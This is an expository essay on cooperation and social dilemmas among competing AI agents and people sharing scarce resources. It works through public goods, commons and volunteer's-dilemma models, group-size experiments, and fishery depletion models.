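# Cooperation among competing AI agents with scarce resources: two players and many

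## The games and what is held fixed when agents are added

AI agents that work for different users or toward different goals often draw on the same resources, such as computing time, bandwidth, money, or fish in a simulated lake. When the supply can't cover what they want or need, each agent may restrain itself, take as much as it can get, or try to shut the others out. Game theorists have studied such conflicts since about 1950, and their best-known model has two players. AI agents that act for people will often meet in much larger groups, where findings from two-player games may not hold.

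Two people each run an AI assistant that depends on the same web service, which can answer 100 requests a minute and slows down for everyone when demand exceeds that. At 50 requests a minute each, both assistants run smoothly. If one assistant doubles its rate, total demand rises by half, both users notice the delay, and the user who kept to 50 knows who caused it. If twenty people share the service, an equal share is five requests a minute. An assistant that doubles its rate then adds only 5 percent to total demand, and none of the other nineteen users can tell from the delay who is responsible. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case like this. Its assistants affect one another only through the shared service and cannot negotiate. They also act too fast for users to approve individual requests, so users can oversee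 only their assistants' general policies.

The assistants face a social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines this as a situation in which each individual gets a higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone gets less if all defect than if all cooperate. To cooperate here means to give something up or show restraint for the group's benefit, and to defect means to decline to do so. Both conditions compare only an individual's own payoffs, so nobody has to work out whether a delayed request hurts one user more than an extra request helps another. Self-interest alone does not create a dilemma. Dawes gives the contrasting example of Adam Smith's baker, who feeds the neighbourhood by pursuing his own profits. There would also be no dilemma if the service had plenty of spare capacity, since one assistant could double its request rate without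 slowing anyone.

The simplest social dilemma is the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In the table, each assistant either restrains its rate or floods the service. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's. The numbers are only examples.

| | Column restrains (cooperates) | Column floods (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row restrains (cooperates)** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row floods (defects)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

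If Column restrains, Row gets 3 by restraining and 5 by flooding. If Column floods, Row gets 0 by restraining and 1 by flooding. Flooding is better for Row either way, and the same is true for Column, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the payoffs T (the temptation to defect alone, here 5), R (the reward for joint cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for joint defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. Some definitions add that R must be at least the average of T and S. Otherwise the assistants could do better by taking turns flooding than by steady restraint, and on a real rate-limited service taking turns may well be the sensible arrangement.

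Joint flooding is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium if the players meet only once. In a repeated game, the same players play many times and can react to earlier rounds. A discount factor between 0 and 1 is the weight given to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the two did not defect in every round. John Nash, in comments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thought it unrealistic to expect people to reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also noted that in a game with no fixed end, cooperation is an equilibrium when it is sustained by the threat to defect for ever after the other player's first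 defection.

Experiments on such games use two kinds of artificial player. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards. A language-model agent uses a large language model to make its decisions or write its strategy. Neither kind necessarily computes an equilibrium before acting.

### From two players to n

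Here n is the number of agents in one game. With n = 2, a cooperator gives up some of its own payoff so that the other player gets a larger benefit. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, point out that this description has several meanings once there is a third player. Each of the others might get the whole benefit, they might split it, or nobody might get anything until enough players cooperate. Each meaning gives a different game, and researchers have used all of them.

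In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r and shared equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. A contributor gets back r/n for each unit it puts in, which is called the marginal per-capita return, m. Contributing is a loss for the player when m is below 1 and a gain for the group when r is above 1.

In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock, and what one takes is lost to the others. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) treats commons dilemmas as social dilemmas in which general non-cooperation seriously threatens to deplete the resource. In an example from Dawes, a pasture feeds ten bulls to 1,000 pounds each, but adding an eleventh reduces every bull to 900 pounds. A herder who had one bull and adds the eleventh now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000,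 while the total weight of cattle on the pasture falls by 100 pounds.

In a threshold game, nobody benefits unless enough players cooperate. When the benefit is an averted disaster, the game is usually called a collective-risk dilemma. A player does better by cooperating than by defecting if the group is one contribution short and the benefit is worth more to that player than the contribution. If the threshold is out of reach, or others have already met it, contributing earns nothing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a collective-risk game, notes in its review of earlier work that such games have many equilibria and that the risk of collective failure can turn a trap in which everyone defects into a coordination problem.

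The stag hunt is a coordination problem. Each hunter can join the hunt for a stag, which succeeds only if all of them join, or catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is better than a hare, and a hare is better than a failed stag hunt. The game has two equilibria, one where everyone hunts the stag and one where everyone catches hares. No hunter gains by leaving a hunt that the others have joined, but a hunter who doubts the others has good reason to go after a hare. Dawes's strict conditions for a social dilemma require defecting to be better whatever the others do, so neither the stag hunt nor the threshold game qualifies. Many authors use the term more loosely, and Willis and colleagues count the threshold game among their dilemmas.

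### What changes with each added agent

Suppose eighteen new users join the two already sharing the web service. The provider can keep the limit at 100 requests a minute, which cuts an equal share from 50 to 5. Or it can add 50 requests for every new user, so that twenty users share 1,000 and an equal share stays at 50. A researcher could describe either experiment as going from two agents to twenty, but the fixed limit also increases scarcity, so a bad outcome might come from either change.

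Public goods have the same ambiguity, and *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2014) tested both versions with people recruited online to play a game once, for small sums. In the public goods game, each player had 10 cents and got back half of whatever was in the pot, whether 4 or 40 people played. Holding m at 0.5 raises the multiplier from 2 to 20, so full cooperation is worth far more in the large group. Average contributions rose from 3.92 cents with 4 players to 6.91 cents with 40. In the n-person prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator paid 10 cents to create 30 cents for the others to share, so each other player's share fell from 30 cents in a group of two to 3 cents in a group of eleven. Cooperation fell from 41 percent with two players to 26 percent with eleven.

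So larger groups cooperated more in one experiment and less in the other. Both results can stand, because the experiments held different things fixed. (They are not equally firm. Each condition had between 62 and 78 people, and the fall in the prisoner's dilemma only just passes the usual test of significance, at p = 0.04, against p = 0.0002 for the rise in the public goods game.)

Barcelo and Capraro conclude that the "pure" effect of group size is negative, and that larger groups cooperate more only where size also raises the benefit of cooperation or lowers its cost. Their data do not require that interpretation, because adding people always changes some benefit too. Either the total benefit of a cooperative act stays constant and each recipient gets less, or each recipient's benefit stays constant and the total grows. Which of these counts as merely adding people depends on the resource.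 Published software can benefit each user just as much when more people use it, whereas a shared rate limit leaves less for each user.

Many real cases lie in between, because a shared good pays off quickly at first and then reaches its limits. Capraro and Barcelo tested this with 1,195 people in groups of 3 to 100. Each of the first ten cooperators raised everyone's payoff, and further cooperators added nothing. Cooperation rose with group size up to 15 and then declined slowly. The exact peak is uncertain, however. A quadratic curve fitted to all group sizes showed no significant effect. Capraro and Barcelo found the significant rise and fall when they split the data at 15, which they chose because cooperation was highest there.

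Adding agents can also change how many of them must cooperate. Suppose the web service stays up as long as two assistants hold back. If there are only two assistants, both must hold back, and the game is a stag hunt. If there are twenty, two volunteers are enough and the other eighteen can free-ride. If half of the assistants must hold back, a group of twenty needs ten volunteers. Willis and colleagues set their threshold at half the group, for groups of 4 to 256, but their other games scale differently. In their public goods game the multiplier stays at 2, so m falls from 0.5 in a group of 4 to less than 0.01 in a group of 256, which makes the private incentive much weaker. In their common-pool game the full stock grows in proportion to the number of users, so the starting supply per user stays the same.

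Games also differ in monitoring, the information that agents receive about what the others did. In a two-player game, a player can usually work out the other's move from its own payoff. Among twenty, players may see every choice, only a total, or only their own results. In Willis and colleagues' games, players learn only how many cooperated in the previous round.

Punishment depends partly on this and partly on whom a sanction hits. An assistant that answers flooding with flooding hurts only the culprit when there are two assistants, but also hurts eighteen bystanders when there are twenty. Separate fines avoid harming bystanders but still have to reach the culprits. *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size* (2016), a study of a threshold game about climate protection, found that larger groups contributed less and had more trouble reaching the target when free-riders had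 some chance of escaping the fine.

A study can also have more agents than n, the number of players in a single game. One of the experiments by Willis and colleagues has a population of 512 users, but each game has 4 or 64 players. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how norms emerge among language-model agents, tests groups of 3, 4 and 6 in populations of 12, and groups of 4 and 8 in populations of 16. It also varies the marginal per-capita return, which is 0.4 in the main runs and 0.5 or 0.8 in others. To keep that return at 0.4, a group of 3 needs a multiplier of 1.2 and a group of 8 needs 3.2. A reader needs to know the multiplier or the return to tell what a comparison between the two groups measured.

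### Three questions about cooperation

Whether many agents can cooperate involves three questions, and a study may answer only one of them. One is whether cooperation is an equilibrium. That depends on the payoffs, what the agents can observe and how much they value later rounds, and a theorist can often answer this question before any agent acts.

Actual agents may fail to coordinate even when none of them has a reason to defect. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared people and language-model agents in a guessing game in which a group tries to hit a common target and players receive feedback only on the group as a whole. Both did worse in larger groups, and the decline was often steeper for the language models. Some people kept the same number for the entire game, which left fewer players who had to adjust to each other. The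 share of people who did this rose with group size, but no language-model agent did it. Larger groups can therefore do badly without any selfishness, and an experimenter who sees only the poor result may mistake a coordination failure for selfishness, or the reverse.

Cooperation within a group does not always benefit people outside it. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the players who "cooperate" are two bank robbers who keep silent. Two assistants that agree to divide all 100 requests between themselves solve their own dilemma but may leave a third user with nothing. Sellers who jointly keep prices high cooperate in the same technical sense, at their customers' expense. Barcelo and Capraro cite repeated experiments on price competition in which cooperation broke down completely with as few as four sellers, an outcome that benefits buyers.

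## What one agent gains by cooperating in a larger group

When agents meet only once, they cannot reward restraint or respond to defection in a later round. An agent's gain from cooperating then depends only on the payoffs of that one game. The public goods game is the simplest example of how those payoffs change with group size, n.

Each player starts with an endowment y, and player i puts x_i of it into the pot. With m as the marginal per-capita return (r/n), the player ends up with

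payoff of i = y − x_i + m(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n)

A player who contributes one more unit gets m back, and so loses 1 − m overall. Each of the n players receives m from that unit, so the group as a whole gains nm − 1, which equals r − 1. A dilemma exists only if the player's loss and the group's gain are both positive, so m has to lie between 1/n and 1.

The table works out both quantities for a fixed multiplier of 1.6 and for a fixed m of 0.4.

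| n | m if r = 1.6 | Private cost if r = 1.6 | Group's gain if r = 1.6 | Private cost if m = 0.4 | Group's gain if m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.984 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 39 |

With the multiplier fixed, the private cost of contributing a unit quadruples as the group grows from two players to eight, while the group gains no more from that unit. With m fixed, the private cost stays at 0.6 and the group's gain rises with each added player. The entry for two players with m = 0.4 is negative because each unit contributed returns only 0.8 to the pair. Both players are right to keep their money, so there is no dilemma. An experimenter who wants a dilemma at every group size from two players up, with m held constant, has to choose a value above 0.5.

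The two cases also differ in how many players must contribute for the contributors to do at least as well as if nobody had. The minimum is 1/m, rounded up to a whole number. If r is held at 1.6, that means both members of a pair, three out of four, five out of eight, and 63 out of 100. If m is held at 0.4, three contributors are enough in a group of any size.

A player that cares only about its own payoff contributes nothing in any of these games, because contributing always lowers that payoff. The size of the loss matters for players with other motives. Suppose a player values a unit that someone else receives at w units of its own. It contributes if m + wm(n − 1) is greater than 1. With r at 1.6, w has to exceed 0.25 in a pair, 0.5 in a group of four and 0.57 in a group of eight. With m at 0.4, w has to exceed 0.5 in a group of four, 0.21 in a group of eight and about 0.015 in a group of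 a hundred. So a mildly altruistic player could free-ride in one large group and contribute in another of the same size, depending on m.

### Olson's argument

The best-known claim about group size is the economist Mancur Olson's, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". One member of a small group may gain enough from a shared good to provide some of it alone, but in a large group each member's share of the benefit is too small to make that worthwhile.

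Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, distinguish two reasons for this. One member's shirking is less noticeable in a larger group. Each member also gets a smaller share of the benefit, but only if the benefit has to be divided. This second reason is the fixed-multiplier case in the table.

*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) gives the example of a university department that shares computer terminals among all its members. A department of 100 needs ten times as many terminals as a department of 10, so a member who buys one for $500 raises her own access by a tenth in the small department but by only a hundredth in the large one. To buy one out of self-interest, she must value full access at more than $5,000 in the small department and more than $50,000 in the large one, so Olson is right in this case that members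 of larger groups have less reason to contribute.

They also describe buying a software licence for a shared computer. The licence cost the same however many colleagues used the program, and sharing it took nothing away from them, so they made it available to everyone. For goods like this, a larger group is more likely to include somebody who will pay. Suppose one computer user in a hundred has both the money and the interest to buy an installation's connection to an outside network. Then about 10 percent of installations with 10 users will have a connection, as will about 60 percent of those with 100 users and practically all of those with 1,000.

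Larger groups also benefit from differences between their members. If each user is willing to give exactly $5 toward a $125 program, 25 users are needed to pay for it. If the amounts vary around $5 with a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most generous users in a group of 100 can cover the price, and in a group of 10,000 only the 16 most generous are needed.

Esteban and Ray add that Olson's conclusion can fail even when the members must divide the benefit. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and each further unit of effort is a greater burden on a member than the one before. A member's tenth hour of lobbying in a week, for example, is probably a greater burden than the first. Doubling a group halves each member's stake, but if the burden rises steeply enough, members cut their effort by less than half and the group's total effort goes up. The linear public goods game leaves this effect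 out, since every unit in it is equally burdensome.

### When one volunteer is enough

Oliver and Marwell's network example assumes that each user's willingness to pay doesn't depend on how many others could pay instead. But a user who expects somebody else to pay may well decide not to. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which players take this into account.

Suppose the web service has crashed and restarts once any assistant files a report. A working service is worth b to each user, and filing reduces the filer's payoff by c, which is less than b. An assistant should file only if nobody else will, so neither choice is always better.

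In the symmetric equilibrium, every assistant stays silent with the same probability q. Filing yields b − c for certain. Staying silent yields b unless all n − 1 others are silent too. For assistants to be willing to do either, the two options must be equally good:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody files is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If filing costs a quarter of what the service is worth, each of two assistants files with probability 0.75, and neither files about 6 percent of the time. With ten assistants, each files with probability 0.14, and the chance that nobody files is about 21 percent. It would be about one in a million if each still filed with probability 0.75. As n grows, the equilibrium chance that nobody files approaches 25 percent.

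The users are no worse off on average, though. Each expects b − c at every group size, because each assistant files less often in a larger group, and the savings offset the losses from longer outages. But the users miss out on more as the group grows, since a single report would give them an average of b − c/n, which rises with n.

The game also has equilibria in which one particular assistant always files and the others never do, so someone always files, whatever the value of n. To reach one of these equilibria, the assistants need a way to decide who files, such as a rota.

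Real groups may do better than the symmetric equilibrium. Oliver and Marwell observe that when the power goes out, someone nearly always calls the company, and that larger outages usually bring more calls even if a smaller share of customers call. This is an everyday observation rather than a test, and making a phone call takes very little effort.

A threshold game requires several volunteers, and the effect of n depends on whether the required number grows with n. The next table gives the chance of failure in the symmetric equilibrium with the most volunteering. In this table, c/b is held at 0.25 and volunteers lose c even if too few others join them.

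| n | One volunteer needed | Two needed | Half the group needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 21% | 28% | 40% |
| 20 | 23% | 33% | 100% |

If two volunteers are always enough, a larger group fails more often, but the chance of failure levels off below 40 percent. If half the group is needed, nobody volunteers in a group of 20. A player's contribution matters only if exactly nine of the other 19 volunteer, and the chance of that is never more than about 18 percent, while volunteering is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 25 percent.

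Whenever more than one volunteer is needed, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody volunteers. In other equilibria, exactly the required number volunteer, so here too a way of assigning the job would remove the problem.

### Experiments with people

People contribute in one-shot games where a selfish player would give nothing, so experimenters can measure whether contributions change with group size. Barcelo and Capraro held m at 0.5 and found higher contributions with 40 players than with 4. The share of people who gave nothing fell from 48 to 21 percent, and the share who gave all ten cents rose from 31 to 61 percent. If everyone gave all ten cents, each player would end up with 20 cents in the group of 4 and two dollars in the group of 40.

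The largest early study is *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* by Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), with 1,908 students in 87 experiments. The students played ten rounds in groups of 4, 10, 40 or 100. Because they could react to one another, the results do not carry over directly to games played once. Groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10 when m was 0.30, but group size made no discernible difference when m was 0.75. In groups of 40 with m at 0.03, contributions fell sharply over the ten rounds.

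Most of these students played for course credit, and because of how their earnings were converted into credit, they gave up less by contributing in large groups. Isaac and colleagues placed each student's earnings on a scale from the lowest to the highest that student could have made, and awarded up to three points on the final grade based on that position. The highest possible earnings are far greater in a group of 100, so each token kept was worth far less in points. With m at 0.30, a student who contributed every token in every round gave up about 1.3 points in a group of 4 and about 0.07 points in a group of 100. This can't be the whole explanation, because contributions were even higher in three sessions where groups of 40 played for cash, but it is a reason to give the credit sessions less weight.

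For *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, Diederich and colleagues (2016) recruited 1,110 people from the general population into groups of 10, 40 and 100. A tenfold increase in group size raised efficiency by 10 percent. The effect emerged with repeated play, so it is weak evidence about a single encounter.

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found that larger groups did worse when m fell as the group grew. In the 1994 data, groups of 4 with m at 0.75 contributed consistently more than groups of 10 with m at 0.30, even though full cooperation was worth the same to each player because both groups had a multiplier of 3.

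In *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues tested Olson's claim with much lower returns. They linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together for cash, again over ten rounds. The first round comes closest to a one-shot game. The table shows contributions as shares of the endowment.

| Group size | m | Multiplier | First round | All ten rounds |
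|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 42% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 36% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 32% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 39% | 23% |

Weimann and colleagues rejected the claim, which they attributed to Olson, that a large group with m close to zero is unlikely to provide the good at all. Even people who got back only two cents for each euro they gave contributed about 30 percent of their money in the first round. At a given m, groups of 100 gave slightly more than groups of 60.

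But Olson also claimed that larger groups fall further short of what would be best for them, and the same table gives this some support. The multiplier was 2 for both the groups of 8 and the groups of 100 with m at 0.02, but the groups of 100 contributed half as much over the ten rounds.

Weimann and colleagues suggest that people respond to the gap between m and 1/n, the value of m above which cooperation benefits the group. The gap is 0.125 for the groups of 8 but only 0.003 for the groups of 60 with m at 0.02. Players in those groups of 60 could easily miss that cooperating benefits anyone. Weimann and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the first results, then tested it on eight new combinations of n and m and report that it held.

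None of this explains why people cooperated less in groups of 11 than in groups of 2 in Barcelo and Capraro's n-person prisoner's dilemma, where the cost to a cooperator (10 cents) and the benefit to the others (30 cents) stayed the same.

One possible explanation is that people dislike being ahead of others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector finishes 40 cents ahead of the other player in a pair but only 13 cents ahead of each of the others in a group of 11, so there is less to feel bad about in the larger group. This explanation would predict no change in the public goods game, where a lone defector is ten cents ahead at any group size. Concern for the group's total payoff would predict the rise in the public goods game but no change in the prisoner's dilemma. Barcelo and Capraro show that neither motive alone fits both results. Capraro's own model, in which people imagine how the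 game would go if they formed coalitions, predicts both directions correctly, but the amounts it predicts are far from the actual ones.

In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) had the same people play in groups of different sizes. The benefit stopped growing after 10 cooperators in one version and after 20 in the other, but this difference did not affect cooperation. Cooperation rose with group size. They estimated that the odds of a person cooperating were about 1.8 times as high in a group of 40 as in a group of 5. They found no peak at a middle size, whereas Capraro and Barcelo had found one in an earlier experiment. About half of the participants defected every time, so the effect came from a minority.

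However, everyone started in the group of 40 and moved down to the group of 5 over several months. Participants learned nothing about the results along the way, but they may still have become less generous over time, which would look the same as an effect of group size.

In these experiments, contributions tend to fall when each contributor's return shrinks as the group grows, and to hold steady or rise when it doesn't. The results therefore do not support a general law that larger groups cooperate less, or that they cooperate more. They also describe only people. An artificial agent that maximises its own payoff in a single game would contribute nothing in any of these public goods games, whether it had three partners or ninety-nine.

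The public goods experiments also did not compare two players with three, since their smallest groups had four members. Barcelo and Capraro cite one experiment that did, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with groups of two to five and a constant cost and benefit. Pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but cooperation did not differ significantly among groups of three, four and five.

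## How more users deplete a shared resource

Each unit that one user takes from a common-pool resource makes the remaining units harder to get or leaves less to regrow, whereas a contribution to a linear public good adds the same amount however much others have already given.

*Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 article in *Science*, describes an open pasture like the one in Dawes's example. Hardin counts a herdsman's gain from adding an animal as nearly +1 and his share of the damage from overgrazing as only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and Hardin concludes that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all".

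Hardin's numbers need a small correction, because if an extra animal brings in 1 unit and does 1 unit of damage in total, the group breaks even. With n herdsmen, the group loses only if the total damage, D, is greater than 1, and a selfish herdsman adds the animal only if his share, D/n, is less than 1. Adding herdsmen shrinks each one's share, so more harmful acts become worthwhile to the individual. For example, if an animal does 3 units of damage, two herdsmen would bear 1.5 units each and neither would add it, but ten would bear only 0.3 each and all of them would.

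The economist H. Scott Gordon had already analysed overfishing in a similar way in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). He argued that depletion and overexploitation are signs that the sea yields no economic rent, the surplus left after the costs of fishing. Since nobody owns the fish, any surplus attracts more fishing until the surplus is gone.

### Crowding within a single season

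Hardin's herdsmen never stop adding animals, and Gordon's fishermen stop only when no profit is left. A simple model covers the cases in between, in which a fixed number of users share a fishery for one season.

A user who takes x tons earns x(a − bX), where X is everyone's total catch. The profit per ton starts at a and falls by b with each ton caught, because the fish become harder to find. One more ton earns its owner a − bX, but it also lowers the profit on the owner's existing catch by bx. A selfish user stops when the two are equal. If all users take the same amount, x is X/n, so

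a − bX = bX/n, which gives X = n/(n+1) × a/b

A group maximizing total profit would count the loss on everyone's catch, bX, instead of only the loss on one user's catch, bX/n. It would stop at X = a/(2b) and earn a²/(4b). The selfish users together earn (a²/b) × n/(n+1)², which is a fraction 4n/(n+1)² of that maximum.

In the table, a is $12 and b is 10 cents, so profit disappears at 120 tons.

| Users | Total catch (tons) | Profit per ton | Total profit | Share of best attainable |
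|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $6.00 | $360 | 100% |
| 2 | 80 | $4.00 | $320 | 89% |
| 3 | 90 | $3.00 | $270 | 75% |
| 5 | 100 | $2.00 | $200 | 56% |
| 10 | 109 | $1.09 | $119 | 33% |
| 100 | 119 | $0.12 | $14 | 4% |

Two users do only slightly worse than a single owner would. The third user reduces the surviving share by 14 percentage points, more than any other addition. As n grows, the total catch approaches 120 tons and the profit approaches zero, which is Gordon's result. Every user in this model eventually stops increasing its catch because crowding makes each further ton less profitable, whereas Hardin's herds grow "without limit".

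A user who holds back alone achieves little. If one of two users cuts its catch from 40 tons to 30, the other does best by raising its own from 40 to 45. The first user's profit then falls from $160 to $135, and the other user catches half of the fish it spared. With ten users, the other nine take 90 percent of whatever the tenth gives up, once they have adjusted.

### A stock that has to regrow

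The one-season model leaves out the effect of today's catch on next year's fish. Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980) includes this effect in a model of two countries that fish the same waters. The model extends easily to n users.

The stock is measured in units where it would settle at 1 without fishing. If an amount s remains after the season's catch, the next season starts with s^α, where α is between 0 and 1. For example, if α is 0.5, a remaining stock of 0.25 grows to 0.5. Each user's payoff is the logarithm of its catch, so a 1 percent increase adds the same payoff at any catch size. The discount factor is β.

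Suppose that every user takes a constant fraction of the stock each season, and consider what one user should do with the fish that the others don't take. If it leaves 1 percent more in the water, next season's stock will be α percent larger, the one after that α² percent larger, and so on. Its own future catches grow by the same percentages. After discounting, they are worth

αβ + (αβ)² + (αβ)³ + … = αβ/(1 − αβ)

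for each percent added to what it leaves, while each percent added to its catch today is worth 1. The best ratio of fish left to fish caught is therefore αβ to 1 − αβ. In other words, each user leaves a fraction αβ of whatever the others haven't taken.

Let L be the fraction of the whole stock that remains after everyone has fished, and w the fraction that each user takes. Then L = αβ(L + w), and since the pieces must add up to the whole stock, L + nw = 1. Solving the two equations gives

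L = αβ / (n − (n−1)αβ)

In *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018), Valcarcel Macua, Zazo and Zazo solved the n-user game by two other methods. In both solutions, each user catches (1 − αβ)/(αβ + n(1 − αβ)) of the stock, which leaves the same L.

When α is 0.5 and β is 0.9, a single user leaves 45 percent of the stock. With ten users, nine of them together take 83 percent, and the tenth leaves 45 percent of the remaining 17 percent, or about 8 percent of the total. At this value of α, the long-run stock at the start of a season equals L.

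| Users | Long-run stock | Long-run total catch | Catch compared with a single user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 28% |

A group that maximised its members' total payoff would leave 45 percent of the stock, however many members it had. If ten selfish users took over a stock managed this way, they would together catch 0.42 in the first season instead of 0.25. Their catch would then fall to 0.17 in the second season and 0.11 in the third, and eventually to 0.07.

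Adding users raises the total catch in the one-season model but lowers it in this *Fish Wars*-style model, at least in the long run. Other kinds of models also have this property. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022) describes a fishery spread over an area and proves that it has an equilibrium in which the total harvest goes to zero as the number of players increases.

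The users in this derivation look only at the current stock. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) calls an equilibrium among such users a "feedback Nash equilibrium". Users who also remember what the others did can make their restraint depend on it. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied such strategies for the Great Fish War and worked out when they lead to an outcome where no user can do better without making another worse off. The figures above therefore describe users who cannot or do not respond to one another's past behaviour.

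### What scarcity adds

In both models, users treat a small resource no worse than a large one. Doubling b in the one-season model halves both the best catch and the equilibrium catch, but ten users still keep 33 percent of the best attainable profit. If the waters in the Great Fish War can support only half as many fish, every long-run stock and catch is half as large, but ten users still leave 8 percent.

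For the same reason, a larger resource would not protect a larger group. Even if the fishery grows in proportion to the number of users, ten users still lose two-thirds of the profit they could have had. In these models, the loss occurs because each user bears a smaller share of the damage as the group grows, not because there is less supply per user. Scarcity would matter too only if the models included something that does not shrink along with the resource.

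Suppose a resource regrows by 100 units each season and every agent needs at least 12 units a season to survive. (For an AI assistant, this minimum might be the lowest request rate at which it can finish its work.) Eight agents need 96 units, so all of them can survive. Nine agents need 108 units, so if they take only the regrowth and divide it equally, each gets about 11.1 units and none survives.

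The nine could make up the missing 8 units from the stock. A reserve of 80 units would last ten seasons if regrowth stayed at 100, so restraint in good years can carry everyone through a temporary shortage. In a permanent shortage, at most eight can survive. The agents then do no better if they all show restraint than if they all grab, so they no longer face a social dilemma in Dawes's sense, but they still have to decide who goes without. A lottery for eight places would give each agent an 89 percent chance of survival. If an agent can survive one season with nothing, the agents could also take turns, each sitting out one season in nine and receiving 12.5 units in the others.

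Scarcity matters even with fewer than nine agents. One of four agents could take 64 units and still leave 12 for each of the others, but if one of eight takes 17, the other seven get only 11.9 each and all die. A 5 percent fall in regrowth would also make it impossible for all eight to survive.

A collapse threshold has a similar effect. Suppose the fish in the Great Fish War die out if the stock at the start of a season is below 0.1. Five users who keep the long-run stock at 0.14 are safe. If the waters could support only half as many fish, the same behaviour would push the stock toward 0.07 and the fish would die out. Two users would still keep the stock above 0.1. Users who know about the threshold may fish less as they approach it, since each would lose all its future catches if the fish died out.

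In *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave groups of people in a laboratory a resource that overuse could destroy. When equilibrium play carried a real risk of destruction, every group destroyed the resource, in most cases quickly. Some games also had a completely safe equilibrium with nearly the best attainable profit, but the groups did not settle on it. So users who know the threshold may have a reason for restraint and still fail to coordinate on it.

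Scarcity can also make users impatient. An agent that has a 56 percent chance of surviving until next season should multiply its discount factor by 0.56, which reduces 0.9 to about 0.5. Two such agents in the Great Fish War leave 14 percent of the stock, the same share that five agents leave when they are sure to survive. An agent that will die without food today has no selfish reason to leave any fish.

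But users can also be impatient because they have many other options. In *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2002) points out that such users may exhaust one resource and move on to the next. She also expects scarcity to encourage cooperation up to a point. While a resource is plentiful, its users have little reason to spend time agreeing on rules, and once they have nearly destroyed it, rules can no longer achieve much. She therefore thinks users are likely to organise only after they notice substantial scarcity, though a sudden shortage may not give them enough time.

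### Ostrom's objection to Hardin

In Hardin's pasture and in both models, users act separately and take the rules as given. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, disputes the assumption that resource users care only about immediate gains and will not cooperate to overcome the dilemma. Her earlier book, *Governing the Commons* (1990), describes people who made their own rules for mountain meadows in Japan and Switzerland, water projects in the Philippines and California, and fisheries in Canada and Turkey. Some of the arrangements it examines were stable, while others were fragile and failed. Ostrom accepts that the standard theory works where users are strangers to one another or cannot communicate, but she objects to applying it everywhere.

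*Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource* (Walker, Gardner and Ostrom, 1990) tested the theory in the laboratory with a game structured like the one-season model. As Ostrom describes it, eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens per round, which they could invest in a shared resource or in an activity with a fixed return. The group earned most if it invested 36 tokens in the resource, but the selfish equilibrium was 8 tokens each, or 64 in total. These numbers match the formula, since an optimum of 36 means profit disappears at 72 tokens, and eight-ninths of 72 is 64. The formula also gives the predicted profit, 39 percent of the maximum.

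Later experiments added face-to-face discussion. Players could agree on a plan, but nobody enforced it, and they made their decisions privately afterwards.

| Players | Tokens each | Discussion | Share of best attainable profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | None | 34% |
| 8 | 10 | Before every round | 99% |
| 8 | 25 | None | 21% |
| 8 | 25 | Once | 55% |
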